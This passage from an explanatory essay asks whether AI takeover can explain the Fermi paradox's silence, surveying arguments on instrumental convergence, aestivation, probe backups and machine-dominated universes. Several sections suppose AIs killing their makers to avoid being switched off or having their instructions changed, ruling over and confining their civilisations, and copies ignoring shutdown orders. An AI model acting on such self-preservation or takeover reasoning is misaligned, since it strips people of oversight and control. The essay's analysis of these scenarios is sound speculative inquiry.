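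The first three explanations work equally well whether or not biological species keep control of their AI. Shulman asked why control should matter to the other two. A civilisation could destroy itself under friendly AI, or under AI systems that had killed their makers and then fought each other with nuclear weapons. Either kind of civilisation could send out colonists or stay at home. He said that losing control helps explain the filter only if it makes one of these outcomes much more or less likely.

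Shulman's opponent in the debate had a good answer in the case of the last explanation. Suppose that every biological civilisation, for whatever reason, prefers to stay at home. If some of them lose control of their AI, it will not have the goals they chose and will have no reason to share that preference. We would then expect to see at least one part of the universe converted into paperclips (the standard example of an absurd goal pursued without limit). Control therefore matters more than Shulman allowed, because the more often AI escapes its makers' control, the harder it is to explain the silence by the wisdom or contentment of biological species.

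### Why an AI would want more than one planet

Premise 2 is instrumental convergence, which Bailey used to explain why AI might come into conflict with people. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "basic AI drives", and Bostrom developed the idea. It implies that an AI would have reason to spread beyond Earth after a takeover. The Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that stayed there would give up nearly all the Sun's energy and that of every other star in the galaxy. An AI that proves theorems could use that energy to build far more computers, while one that makes steel would eventually run out of iron on Earth.

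A takeover AI would also have reasons to start early. Stars keep burning their fuel, so an AI that waits has less to collect. If several AIs are likely to appear in the galaxy, one that begins a thousand years ahead of its nearest rival could gather the resources to win any later conflict. Sending the first probe need not take many resources if the probe can build others when it arrives.

One commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* thought these pressures were so general that an AI would refrain from spreading only if someone had designed it to. The commenter inferred that an AI that does not spread to other stars is probably a failed attempt at a friendly one, because its programmers must have deliberately penalised acquiring resources.

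### An AI that is easily satisfied

The step from premise 2 to premise 3 is the weakest part of the argument, because an extremely competent AI could have very modest goals. Bailey used the orthogonality thesis to argue that a brilliant machine might not share our values, but the thesis equally allows for such a machine to have modest goals.

A commenter on Lewis's post described an AI instructed to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It might stimulate the pleasure centres of everyone's brain, work out how to blow up the Sun, and shut down with its task complete. Its makers' civilisation would then have ended without anything from it reaching other stars.

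The reply was that such an AI would still have more to do if it were trying to make success as probable as it could, because there is always a small chance that something has gone wrong. The explosion may have failed, or aliens may restore the Sun. Probes would take few resources to send, so the AI might as well send some out and use whatever they find to make certain. The person who had suggested the example then imagined scientists studying an alien probe and finding that its purpose was to return to a star that blew up ten thousand years ago and check that it had really been destroyed.

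This reply is clever but depends on how the AI treats small probabilities. An AI that keeps trying to raise its certainty from 99.9999 to 99.99999 per cent will always have a use for another star, but one that stops when it is sure enough will not. Another AI might have a goal that makes sense only while people exist and that forbids it to create more people. If it accidentally caused their extinction, it would have nothing left to do.

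If an AI with such modest goals took over a civilisation, the most likely reason would be to stop people from switching it off or changing its instructions. A rival that arose around another star could also interfere with it, and could arrive with a great advantage, so the same motive gives the AI some reason to spread.

An AI that sent out colonists could create rivals, though. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson imagines a world government that forbids interstellar settlement because the colonists would escape its control and might together grow stronger than it. He does not discuss AI there, but the same worry applies to it. An AI couldn't closely supervise copies light years away, and their goals might change. A cautious AI could reasonably accept a small risk from strangers to avoid a large one from its own descendants.

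Premise 3 is therefore false as a general rule about AI takeovers, but the argument doesn't need a general rule. At Garrett's rate, if just one civilisation in a million produced an AI that spread, there would already have been 50 or more expansions. A commenter on Lewis's post accepted that some AIs may well be self-contained, but argued that if there is any appreciable chance of one that consumes everything it finds, we should expect to see the result. Anyone defending AI as the filter must show that practically every takeover produces an AI that doesn't spread. That seems unlikely to happen by accident among different species that train their systems by different methods and for different purposes.

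### What happens after the AI stops

An easily satisfied AI that killed its makers and then switched itself off would also be a doubtful filter, because other life on the planet would probably survive. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson notes that the Earth should remain habitable for about another 1.5 billion years. He doubts that any of the very hard evolutionary steps came within the last half billion years, since animals have developed bigger brains fairly steadily over that time. Even a disaster that killed most multicellular life would leave complex cells and sexual reproduction intact, with ample time for something like humans to evolve again. Hanson calls this a delay, not a filter. He was thinking of wars and natural disasters, but the same reasoning applies if an AI removed the dominant species and left other life to evolve.

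Any later intelligent species on the planet might build an AI with different goals, so an AI that stops everything from spreading must either kill practically all life there or remain in charge. Someone in the reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* described an AI of the first kind in a comment on *Superintelligence 27* (2015). It releases microscopic self-copying machines that eat every living thing on Earth, and it has no need to go any further. This would be a true filter if the machines never left the planet.

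If an AI remained in charge, the result would resemble what Hanson calls a disaster of "too much coordination", in which a government prevents any visible expansion for as long as life survives. He considers this not very likely, mainly because it is hard to imagine a ban lasting that long, but not clearly less likely than the death of all life on Earth. An AI might enforce such a ban for longer than any human government could, because it need not age, lose interest or hand over power to a successor. The machines would survive, and their makers might too, but neither would ever spread into space. Of the ways AI could be the filter, this one seems to depend least on luck.

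### A danger without being a filter

One commenter wanted Lewis's title to say that unfriendly AI can't be the *only* Great Filter. On this view, a species that passes one filter isn't guaranteed to survive later ones. We may have already passed one, such as the origin of life, and AI may be a second that will very probably kill us.

The answer was that this uses "filter" for two different things. If AI kills us and then colonises the galaxy, that is a disaster by our standards, but something from Earth has still spread. Calling it a second filter confuses what happens to humanity with the reason we see no sign of other civilisations. The commenter was still right about the danger, because the case for fearing AI comes from what we know about how such systems might behave and doesn't depend on astronomical observations.

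The argument could still affect which dangers people try hardest to prevent. *Superintelligence 27* summarises a version by Kenzi Amodei, who used it to question Bostrom's view that fast progress in computer hardware is bad. Bostrom saw no reason to hurry because he thought the world before superintelligence was fairly safe compared with the moment of its arrival. Amodei replied that if most of the filter lies ahead, and an AI that takes over the universe cannot be part of it, then something else must be stopping civilisations. If a successful superintelligence would protect its makers from later dangers, whatever stops civilisations probably does so before they build one. We should then worry more about engineered diseases, ecological destruction and dangers nobody has thought of yet.

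Another member of the group accepted the reasoning but doubted that the known dangers, even combined, were nearly deadly enough to make up much of the filter, and took this as a reason to think the filter is behind us. That seems more sensible than assuming that some unknown danger makes up the rest.

A third member proposed racing to build self-replicating robots and send them into space, arguing that we cannot tell which technology will destroy us, but we know that a civilisation with such robots in space has passed the filter. Shulman objects to plans of this kind in general. If the filter is ahead of us, a great many civilisations have reached our position, and an idea that occurs to us this easily must have occurred to many of them. It did not save them, so we would need some reason to think that we are very unusual before expecting it to save us.

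## The view that advanced machines stay home or stay hidden

An AI might stay on its home planet because its makers happened to give it a modest goal, but that is unlikely to happen in every civilisation. Other writers have looked for reasons that would keep advanced machines in general at home, or at least out of sight. They need such reasons because, as *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* points out, we have to explain why we see no machines as well as why we see no sign of the civilisations that would have built them.

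### Expansion as a biological habit

In May 2026 the astrophysicist Sergei Popov argued in the Russian newspaper *Troitsky Variant* that AI could end hopes of galactic expansion. As Ivliev summarises the argument, a civilisation eventually becomes too complex for its members to manage, so they hand more of its major decisions to AI. If the main reasons for settling the galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI will reject them and drop the plan.

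This could happen even with the makers alive, prosperous and in charge, if they take good advice. The United States sent people to the Moon largely to beat the Soviet Union, and stopped in 1972 after it had won. An adviser interested only in science might have recommended sending robots from the start. Rudolf Albrecht made a related point in 1988, arguing that the technology needed to settle space could change people's motives for settling it. We should not expect space settlement to repeat the history of the conquistadors or the American frontier.

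Popov refutes bad reasons for expansion, but there are better ones. Energy and raw materials help with almost any goal, as instrumental convergence implies, and a single disaster can destroy a civilisation confined to one planet. Ivliev replies that whether expansion is rational depends on the AI's goals. Even an AI that dismissed a galactic empire as vanity might send out mining machines or observatories.

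In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio argue that machines that can last for billions of years do not make the Fermi paradox much worse. They trace the urge to expand to natural selection. Machines would not evolve that way, so they need not be aggressive or expansionist, and might spend a billion years in quiet contemplation.

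This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that machines must inherit our ambitions. But it shows only that machines need not expand, and explaining the silence requires something close to the claim that they will not. Natural selection could also favour expansion. If some machines travel and make slightly varied copies of themselves while others stay home, the travellers will soon be far more numerous, even though nobody designed them to want to expand.

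*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) assumes, by contrast, that AIs will evolve, but still offers a possible explanation for why we see no sign of them. Evolving AIs would face the same pressure to cooperate that shaped human morality. As they became safer and richer, each further gain would matter less to them, and expansion might no longer seem worth the effort. However, even the very small gain from one more star system might justify sending a probe that takes few resources to build and launch.

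### Turning inward

The futurist John Smart offered a reason for machines to stay close together. His transcension hypothesis, published in 2012, is that advanced civilisations turn inward, towards ever denser and more efficient computation, and invariably end up leaving our universe.

The speed of light gives this idea some support. A signal crosses a computer one metre wide in about three billionths of a second, but takes more than four years to reach the nearest star. To a mind that thought a million times as fast as ours, sending a question there and getting an answer would seem to take over eight million years. A mind spread across several stars could not think as a single mind at anything near that speed. A mind that valued fast thought above everything else would therefore pack its processors as closely as physics allowed.

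These delays count against spreading one mind across the galaxy, but not against gathering the galaxy's resources. A dense computer needs energy, and simple machines could fetch it while the mind stayed at home. Ivliev adds that a civilisation concentrated in one place is vulnerable to a local catastrophe. It could devote nearly all its resources to its inward life and still set aside a tiny fraction for copies elsewhere. To rule out such copies, Smart's defenders would have to show that even this fraction would always do more good at home, however much the civilisation had already used there.

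### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that advanced civilisations are aestivating, as some animals do when they sleep through the hot summer. On this view, the civilisations spread long ago, secured the resources they wanted, and went to sleep until the universe becomes cold enough for them to use those resources well.

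The argument starts from a physical limit on computing, discovered by the physicist Rolf Landauer. A computer that irreversibly changes one bit of information must use at least this much energy:

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the waste heat, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A computer can avoid most of this energy use by working reversibly, without discarding information. But it still has to discard information when it corrects errors and clears memory for new work. A civilisation with a finite supply of energy can therefore make only a finite number of irreversible changes, however good its engineers are.

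Halving the temperature doubles that number. Eventually, the coldest surroundings everywhere in space will be the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, which is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. It cools as the universe expands, and will reach its lowest possible temperature, about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, in some 1.4 trillion years. One joule is enough for about 3 × 10²² irreversible changes today, and would be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many at that lowest temperature. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the energy in the Earth's mass alone could then support more computation than we could do now by burning the whole observable universe.

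A civilisation might sensibly begin computing in about 270 billion years, rather than wait until the universe is at its coldest. The cosmic background radiation will by then have cooled to a hundred-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, the point at which quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors. Each joule would already power 300 million times as much computation as it does today.

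Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that civilisations sleeping at home would not explain the silence, because impatient civilisations could still spread past them. In their proposal, the sleepers expand first and leave machines on guard to stop newcomers from using up the resources and their own members from starting early. The guards might, for example, stop anyone from launching self-replicating probes. All this could be very hard to see, because the expansion in any one place would be brief and the guards would need little energy.

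The sleepers would lose little by letting the stars burn if they can later convert the remaining mass into energy, because a typical star turns less than a tenth of one per cent of its mass into light over its lifetime. Collisions between galaxies waste more, because they can throw gas, stars and dark matter into intergalactic space. Steering a galaxy out of the way over a billion years would release as much light as 500 trillion Suns. We have seen no sign of this, so any sleepers in the regions we have surveyed must not care much about those losses.

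Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, accept that computing has unavoidable physical requirements but deny that waiting reduces them. Clearing one bit of memory moves a fixed amount of entropy, or disorder, somewhere else. The energy needed depends on the temperature of the background radiation only if the entropy is moved into that radiation, and today there are many other places to put it.

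Take a hot object and a cold one. An engine running on the heat that flows between them can clear memory and put the entropy into the colder object, until both reach the same temperature. If S is their combined entropy at the start, and Smax is the most they can hold with the energy they have, the number of bits the engine can clear is

N = (Smax − S) / (k ln 2)

This formula does not include the temperature of the background radiation, so a civilisation could do all this work now without losing anything. It could still use the warmth of the two objects later.

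Waiting begins to pay only when such differences have run out. Suppose a civilisation has nothing left but objects at a uniform 300 degrees above absolute zero, and the cold sky. If C is the amount of heat the objects give up for each degree they cool, and T is the temperature of the sky, the civilisation can clear

N = (C / (k ln 2)) × (300/T − 1 − ln(300/T))

bits before the objects are as cold as the sky. The second bracket is about 94 when T is 3 degrees and about 992 when T is 0.3 degrees. Waiting for the sky to become ten times colder therefore yields more than ten times as much computation, and a civilisation that let its objects cool now would throw that gain away.

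Our universe, with its hot stars and cold planets, is very far from this condition. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation has no reason to begin waiting before it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and exhausted it. Even then, it could build insulated containers around some of the background radiation, store entropy there and recover it later. Building these containers would take matter, which gives the civilisation a further reason to take over as much of the universe as possible.

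This reply seems decisive against waiting now. Sandberg and colleagues had noticed that a resource other than energy could support computation, but thought that a civilisation would probably have to work to create it unless it found a natural supply. Bennett and colleagues answer that natural supplies are everywhere. Their model is simple, and they warn that the real background radiation might behave differently enough to overturn both sides' conclusions about the far future, but this uncertainty doesn't restore the case for waiting now.

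### A ruler that forbids expansion

Whether advanced machines spread may depend less on their goals than on whether someone can stop them. *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, a 2026 post in the LessWrong community, argues that the best explanation for the lack of evidence of alien civilisations is an AI powerful enough to overrule everyone in its civilisation.

The post argues that either humanity is first or something prevents every civilisation like ours from making a large mark on the universe. It considers the first possible but unlikely, and tries to identify the obstacle from the order in which technologies arrive. Large industries in space need enormous amounts of computing for design, robotics and planning. Once that much computing exists, companies can earn more, and sooner, by using it to build AGI, so AGI arrives before any civilisation becomes visible across space. Since people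 are unlikely to limit themselves for long, the post concludes that AGI must limit them.

It could do so in three ways:

- It could kill its makers, but then it would also have to choose to remain small itself.
- It could persuade them to stay at home, but the persuasion would have to work on everybody and last indefinitely.
- It could force them to stay at home. The post considers this the most likely, because an AI might do it for many different reasons, for example if it thought unlimited expansion was dangerous, immoral or likely to corrupt its values.

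A commenter objected, much as Shulman had, that control makes no difference, since we don't see large civilisations of AIs either. The reply was that without a dominant AI we have to explain separately why the makers stay at home and why their AIs do, whereas a dominant AI's preference would explain both.

That is an advantage, but the post explains how a ruler could impose restraint, not why it would want to. One possible motive is Hanson's idea that a government might fear its own colonies. The post is also too quick to dismiss the idea that we are first. Being first would be surprising if the galaxy had produced thousands of civilisations, but if a galaxy like ours usually produces one or none, almost any civilisation will be the first in its galaxy.

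The post nevertheless concludes that AI which helps people without ruling them is probably not a stable possibility, and that AI safety researchers should try to make AI rule as humane as they can. This advice depends on many earlier civilisations having existed, and the post offers no direct evidence that they did.

### Probes too small to notice

Ivliev agrees with Popov that AI would have little interest in prestige, but asks why it would refuse to make backups among the stars. In Ivliev's view a civilisation crosses the decisive threshold when it reaches "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", a system of industry and computing beyond its home planet that can maintain and extend itself with little help from living beings. It needs:

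- AI that can plan and manage distant operations for long periods without constant supervision
- robots that can build, maintain and salvage equipment and carry out some repairs on themselves
- machinery that turns local ice, metals and soil into supplies
- factories that can make or refurbish at least some of the critical parts
- computers and archives that can run for centuries on local energy
- probes with a meaningful chance of reaching nearby stars

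The threshold is much higher than having rockets and space stations, but much lower than using all the energy of a star. A few spare parts, some local repair and a factory that occasionally launches another probe would be enough, even if no probe could copy every part of itself.

Once a civilisation has all this, backups around other stars seem to offer protection for little extra effort. They could survive a war, an engineered disease or a failed AI that destroyed everything at home. They could also preserve scientific knowledge, genomes and cultural records, and study other living planets at close range. The probes would not need to carry passengers, so they could be small and slow and spend centuries switched off, and many could fail without ruining the project.

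Ivliev's example is a 10-kilogram probe travelling at one per cent of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about as much as the sunlight that falls in nine hours on one square kilometre of space near the Earth. A civilisation that launched one a year could send a probe to each of the 10,000 or so star systems within 100 light years over 10,000 years. Each probe's kinetic energy is less than a ten-millionth of the energy humanity uses in a year. Building the probe, slowing it down at its destination and engine losses would all add to the energy needed, but even if they raised it a thousandfold, the total would still be less than a ten-thousandth of humanity's annual use.

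Ivliev expects this kind of expansion to be hard to see. A cautious AI would limit how many copies the probes could make, keep their power use low, avoid disturbing planets with life and communicate rarely. Its machines would leave small, local traces instead of surrounding stars or giving off the waste heat of a galactic industry.

Ivliev concludes that old, stable civilisations probably never crossed the threshold within reach of us, since otherwise we would expect to find their probes. But the fainter the probes, the less we learn from not having found any, particularly while searches for artefacts have covered so little of the solar system. Ivliev prefers to think that nobody came, because this explanation doesn't require every civilisation to be restrained or secretive. That preference is reasonable, but it depends on a general argument about restraint and not on the lack of artefacts.

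### When a backup is worth the risk

Ivliev expresses the case for backups as a condition:

pV > c

V is the value a civilisation places on its long-term survival and on preserving its knowledge and living heritage. p is the chance that a disaster confined to one place will end or reset the civilisation in a billion years if it has no backups elsewhere. c is the share of the civilisation's energy budget that the backups use. If V is 1, meaning it equals the whole budget, and c is a ten-thousandth, the backups are worthwhile for any p above a ten-thousandth.

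The condition treats a backup as if it saved everything. But the probe may never arrive, or may wake up in a damaged state. It may preserve a library that nobody reads, when its makers wanted their civilisation to go on living. It may even carry the same fault that destroyed the AI at home. The condition also leaves out the possibility that a backup will become a rival. A fuller version is

psV > c + rD

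where s is the average share of the value that the backups would save, r is the chance that they produce a dangerous rival over the same billion years, and D is the damage that the rival would do.

Suppose p is one in a hundred, s is one in ten, and a rival would destroy everything, so that D equals V. The backups then save a thousandth of V on average. If r is above one in a thousand, they do more harm than good, even if they require no resources. Ivliev estimates that the expansion could reach between a million and a billion sites within a few million years. If each site has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of producing a rival, r is about one in a thousand with a million sites and about 63 per cent with a billion.

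These figures are only illustrative. A rival around one star might be unable to conquer the others, which would make D much smaller than V. Ivliev also proposes safeguards, including regular inspections and the power to shut down any site. But an order to shut down would take 100 years to reach a probe 100 light years away, and a probe whose goals had changed might ignore it.

A cautious civilisation could also get much of the protection closer to home by burying archives in the comets of its own system. These would survive most disasters on its planet and be far easier to supervise than backups around other stars. The distant backups would help mainly if something ruined the whole system, such as a war among the civilisation's machines or the death of its star. A star like the Sun will die within billions of years, so a civilisation there must eventually leave, but it could move to a small,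 long-lived star and stay there without filling the galaxy.

A rational AI might therefore decide not to send backups to other stars. This weakens Ivliev's claim that expansion is plainly rational more than it weakens the wider argument, which requires only that some civilisations decide the benefits are worth the risk.

### Every civilisation and every faction

All the reasons for staying home or hidden face Hart's objection that a motive explains the silence only if practically every civilisation shares it. Within each civilisation, every group that could launch a probe must share it too. Sandberg and colleagues raise this objection against their own hypothesis, and add that even if staying quiet were rational for every intelligent being, some would not be rational.

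Suppose that 1,000 civilisations have become able to send self-replicating probes, and that over its history each has contained 1,000 groups able to do so independently. That makes a million groups that could start an expansion. The expected number of expansions stays below one only if each group has, on average, less than a one-in-a-million chance of starting one. Popov's sensible advisers would have to convince all the other groups, including any sect that rejected their advice. None of Rees and Livio's contemplative machines could be restless, and none of Smart's dense minds could be explorers. Ivliev recognises that hidden probes face the same difficulty, because all of them would have to remain faint and none could ever begin using resources on a large scale.

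A single ruler is the best answer to the objection. If one AI gains and keeps control of every launch site in its civilisation, the thousand groups no longer matter. That leaves 1,000 decisions instead of a million, and the silence requires fewer than one ruler in a thousand to choose expansion. Such rulers might be common among advanced civilisations, since Sandberg and colleagues suggest that those without good coordination may destroy themselves with their own technology.

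But the 1,000 rulers, which have never met, still all have to decide against expansion. Different species built them for different purposes, so we can't assume that they all morally object to it. Fear of rebellious colonies is a more likely common motive, because it could affect a ruler with almost any goals, though it wouldn't affect them all equally. A ruler that trusted its methods for making faithful copies would have less reason to be afraid, and one that feared attack from another star might think staying home was more dangerous.

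Civilisations would not need to agree if the oldest one imposed its rules on the others. Sandberg and colleagues point out that if we lived inside such a civilisation's territory, its local law would look to us like a universal habit. Its guards could stop younger species from spreading even if the civilisation's original reason for waiting rested on mistaken physics. But this civilisation would already have spread, so it would have passed the Great Filter. Its territory would also have to be very large, because control of the Milky Way alone would not explain why nobody has visibly rebuilt any of the other galaxies we can see. Its guards would also have to limit our technology or bring us into their system before we launched self-replicating probes.

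## The view that most intelligence in the universe is machine

Several writers think that machines are the most common form of intelligence in the universe. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), the historian of astronomy Steven Dick proposed that we live in a "postbiological universe", in which most intelligent life has evolved beyond flesh and blood. The astronomer Seth Shostak, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the philosopher Susan Schneider have argued for similar views. They reason that a species builds AI soon after it builds radios, and that machines can survive far longer and in more places than the species could.

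### From radio to AI

Dick reasoned from the ages of stars. The oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago, when there was enough heavy material for rocky planets. If intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, the first intelligent species would have appeared about 7.5 billion years ago, and the first in our galaxy four or five billion years ago. Other civilisations could therefore be billions of years older than ours.

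He then asked what a technological society would become over such a long time. Cultures change much faster than bodies, and Dick thought the drive to increase intelligence would eventually dominate that change. His "Intelligence Principle" holds that any society that can increase its intelligence will do so, because refusing would endanger it. Genetic engineering can improve a brain only so far, so he expected AI to replace biological intelligence. He thought this would almost certainly happen within 1,000 years of the first electronic computers, perhaps after a period of human-machine hybrids.

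Shostak expects it sooner. He told Gizmodo that a civilisation that invents radio is within 50 years of computers, and probably only another 50 to 100 years from AI. *Electronic E.T.* reports that he bases this on the path humanity seems to be on, with radio arriving in about 1900 and the electronic computer in about 1945. In Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (2015), Rees allowed one or two more centuries before machines overtake us, which now looks slow compared with the forecasts of 2026. If other species follow the same path, we could find one still biological only during a very brief period of its history.

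The machines could then live where their makers could not, because they need no air or liquid water. Rees thinks they might prefer to build large structures in deep space, where they would not have to work against gravity. Shostak has suggested looking near young, hot stars and the centre of the galaxy, which have plenty of energy but would be hostile to biological life. In Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), Schneider adds that an AI is easy to copy, back up and modify. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the transistors in a microprocessor can switch billions of times a second.

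Schneider prefers "postbiological" to "artificial" because the boundary between biological and artificial intelligence is blurred. A species might improve its own brains, one part at a time, until they had little in common with the originals. Its civilisation would then be postbiological, even though no AI had taken control of it.

The short time between inventing radio and building AI is the best-supported part of this case, although the evidence comes from one planet. The Intelligence Principle is more doubtful because it depends on competition. It would be much weaker under a single government with no rivals, which could ban advanced AI as easily as it could ban starships. Dick thought moral and legal restraints would eventually give way, but he admitted that nobody has a theory of cultural evolution that can predict even our own future. Building AI also doesn't necessarily end the biological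 phase of a civilisation's history, even though it starts the machine phase. A species that kept control of its machines might live beside them for as long as the machines lasted.

### A ratio of lifetimes

We can turn the argument into a simple calculation. Suppose that B new technical civilisations appear each year. Each has a biological phase that lasts L_b years on average, and a fraction f of them leave machines that last L_m years on average. The numbers in existence at any moment are

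biological = B × L_b

machine = B × f × L_m

and the ratio of machine to biological is

f × L_m / L_b

If f is 1 per cent, L_m is 100 million years and L_b is 10,000 years, the ratio is 100 to 1. Machines are then a large majority, even though 99 in every 100 civilisations leave none behind.

Dick's own figure is far higher. He compared a biological phase of about 1,000 years with a span of a billion years and concluded that only one civilisation in a million is biological. This sets f at 100 per cent and assumes that the machines last a billion years, although earlier in the same paper he had said only that a civilisation's lifetime could conceivably be that long.

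| Civilisations that leave machines (f) | Machines last (L_m) | Biological phase lasts (L_b) | Machine to biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 billion years | 1,000 years | 1,000,000 to 1 |
| 1% | 100 million years | 10,000 years | 100 to 1 |
| 0.01% | 100 million years | 10,000 years | 1 to 1 |
| 1% | 1 million years | 10,000 years | 1 to 1 |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 to 100 |
| 1% | 100 million years | 100 million years | 1 to 100 |

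The result depends mainly on the gap between the two lifetimes. With the lifetimes from the 100-to-1 example, f can fall to one in 10,000 before machines lose their majority. But if machines last no longer than the biological phase, they can never be the majority, even if every civilisation builds them. The last row covers the case where biological species survive alongside their machines.

In The Conversation, Rees makes the same comparison in words. He assumes that organic civilisations last a few thousand years at most and their electronic descendants last billions, puts these lifetimes into the Drake equation, and concludes that most civilisations would be artificial. The conclusion follows from the lifetimes he assumes, but nobody has observed either of them.

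### Whether machines outlive their makers

Dick expected machines to repair and improve themselves and to pass on everything they had learned, which would make them effectively immortal. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) cautions that we don't know the limits of technology's ability to maintain itself. Dougan thinks machines will remain tools and stop when their makers die out.

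An average lifetime of 100 million years is a demanding requirement. If the risk of a final breakdown is constant, it must be only one in a million per century. If computer chips wear out after 20 years, the machines must replace every chip five million times and keep rebuilding the factories that make them. Nothing in physics obviously rules this out, and life on Earth has lasted much longer by copying itself. But the electronic computer is only about 80 years old, and people have maintained computers throughout that time.

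Energy is a further difficulty. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024) argue in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* that if a technology needs energy to operate and stay in repair, we should not expect long-lived examples to be as common as short-lived ones, because a longer life requires more energy.

That need not make L_m small, because a few survivors can dominate an average, as they can with L in the Drake equation. If only one machine population in 1,000 lasts a billion years, L_m is still at least a million years, which is enough for machines to equal biological civilisations when f is 1 per cent. The average depends largely on how much rarer populations become as their lifetimes increase. Long-lived populations contribute more to it if those that last ten times as long are five times as rare, but short-lived ones contribute more if they are 20 times as rare.

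Ruins don't count towards the ratio. A Dyson sphere, a vast structure that collects a star's light, might give off detectable waste heat long after its builders had gone, even though no intelligence remained there.

The most promising way for machines to last is to keep backups around many stars, as Ivliev suggests. This helps Dick's case but also creates a problem for it, because we would most expect to have noticed machines that survive by spreading.

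### Running the Drake equation 100,000 times

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, tried to find out whether biological or artificial intelligence is more likely. He wrote two versions of the Drake equation, one for each. Because the right values are uncertain, he had a computer pick a value for each factor at random from a wide range, calculate how many detectable intelligences of each kind the galaxy would contain, and repeat this 100,000 times. He averaged at least five such sets of runs, or used a single set of a million runs.

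For most of the factors, he made every power of ten within the range equally likely:

- The galaxy forms 1 to 100 stars a year.
- The fraction of stars with planets is 0.1 to 1, and so is the number of potentially habitable planets per star.
- The chance that a living planet produces intelligence is 0.001 to 1.
- The chance that an intelligent species learns to communicate between the stars is 0.01 to 1.
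- The chance that it builds an AI able to do so is 0.0001 to 1, because De Visscher treats this as an extra step that is just as hard.

The chance that life appears on a habitable planet varied much more widely. Its median was about 0.13, but in one run in ten it was below one in 100,000. Both kinds of intelligence could last from 100 years to 10 billion years. In the main scenario, the median lifetime was 1,000 years for biological intelligence and a million years for AI. De Visscher also tried giving biological intelligence the same lifetimes as AI, and giving AI a median lifetime of 100 million years.

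| Scenario | Milky Way: artificial | Milky Way: biological | Milky Way: neither | Universe: artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 48.2% | 15.7% | 36.1% | 99.52% |
| Equal lifetimes | 48.0% | 29.1% | 22.9% | 99.52% |
| Very long-lived AI | 75.0% | 3.4% | 21.6% | 99.97% |

These percentages are the shares of runs in which each kind of intelligence "dominates". De Visscher counts the Milky Way as dominated by AI whenever the equation gives more than one artificial intelligence, however many biological ones there are. For the observable universe, he requires only one artificial intelligence in about ten billion galaxies. The 99.52 per cent therefore means that AI almost certainly exists somewhere, if his ranges are right, but not that it outnumbers biological intelligence.

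The scenario with equal lifetimes shows how much this rule matters. The galaxy has a median of 68 biological intelligences and 0.68 artificial ones. Biological intelligence is about 100 times as common, yet AI "dominates" in far more of the runs. Even in the main scenario, the medians are close, at 0.46 biological and 0.68 artificial, because AI's longer life roughly makes up for the extra step needed to create it.

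De Visscher defends the rule by arguing that AI would spread much faster than its makers. Exploding stars can cause damage across many light years, so a cautious AI would quickly send copies of itself perhaps tens of thousands of light years away, then fill in the space between. One AI would be enough to occupy the galaxy. This may be true, but he added this behaviour to the simulation as an assumption, and the random draws do not test it.

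It also means that in almost half of the runs of his main scenario, machines should be all around us. De Visscher accepts this and suggests that the machines would see us as neither a threat nor a resource, and would ignore us or quietly study us. They would direct their messages to each other and avoid leaking detectable energy because that would be wasteful. When two AIs met, they would merge, so no rogue AI would be left to reveal their presence.

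A lack of interest in us could explain why nobody has sent us a message, but not why nobody has used the asteroids or the Sun's light, which would be useful even to machines that had never noticed us. De Visscher expects the machines to gather physical resources after they arrive. He thinks they would do it too diffusely for us to see, but nearly all the light from the stars we observe goes unused, and a machine that cared so much about efficiency would have a reason to collect it. The idea that AIs merge whenever they meet is also a guess, and it has to hold without exception.

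### The kind of alien we might meet

In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Wim Naudé reaches a narrower conclusion, that any advanced civilisation we meet will probably be an artificial general intelligence. He applies the Copernican principle, the idea that nothing about our position in the universe is special, and assumes that other civilisations follow the path expected of AI on Earth. On that path, present-day AI grows more capable until it can improve itself, becomes superintelligent, and gains control of its civilisation. It then expands through its galaxy over perhaps millions of years. Some civilisations may have started hundreds of millions of years before ours, so they may have had time to complete this process.

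The weakness is that most of this path is a forecast. Without better evidence, we can reasonably treat the Earth's past as typical, but Naudé also treats a prediction about its future as typical. If that prediction is wrong for the Earth, the Copernican principle gives us no reason to expect that future elsewhere.

His conclusion could still be right for another reason. The civilisations we meet needn't be representative of those that exist. Old civilisations have had more time to reach us, and machines have advantages in travel. Even if nearly all civilisations were biological and stayed at home, the few that reached us could nearly all be machines.

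Naudé thinks such an AI would endanger us. It might destroy any young civilisation it discovered, because it couldn't be sure of that civilisation's intentions or how fast its technology would improve. It might also want our solar system's resources before we could use them. He infers that we should speed up the development of our own AI for protection and keep quiet in the meantime. The advice to hurry is unconvincing. Naudé cites an estimate that we would meet an expanding civilisation in about 500 million years, and a few extra decades spent on making AI safe would hardly matter over such a period. He also calls the paper a thought experiment, and warns that we may be projecting human fears onto machines that would rather cooperate with us or avoid us.

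### Civilisations, minds and places

"Most intelligence is machine" can mean that most civilisations turn into machines, that most minds are machines, or that machines occupy most settled places. Any of these can be true without the others.

Dick and Shostak expect most civilisations to turn into machines, which would put f above a half. Machine populations can outnumber biological ones even if f is much lower. If f is 1 per cent, only one civilisation in 100 makes the change, but machines still make up about 99 per cent of the populations that exist at any one time.

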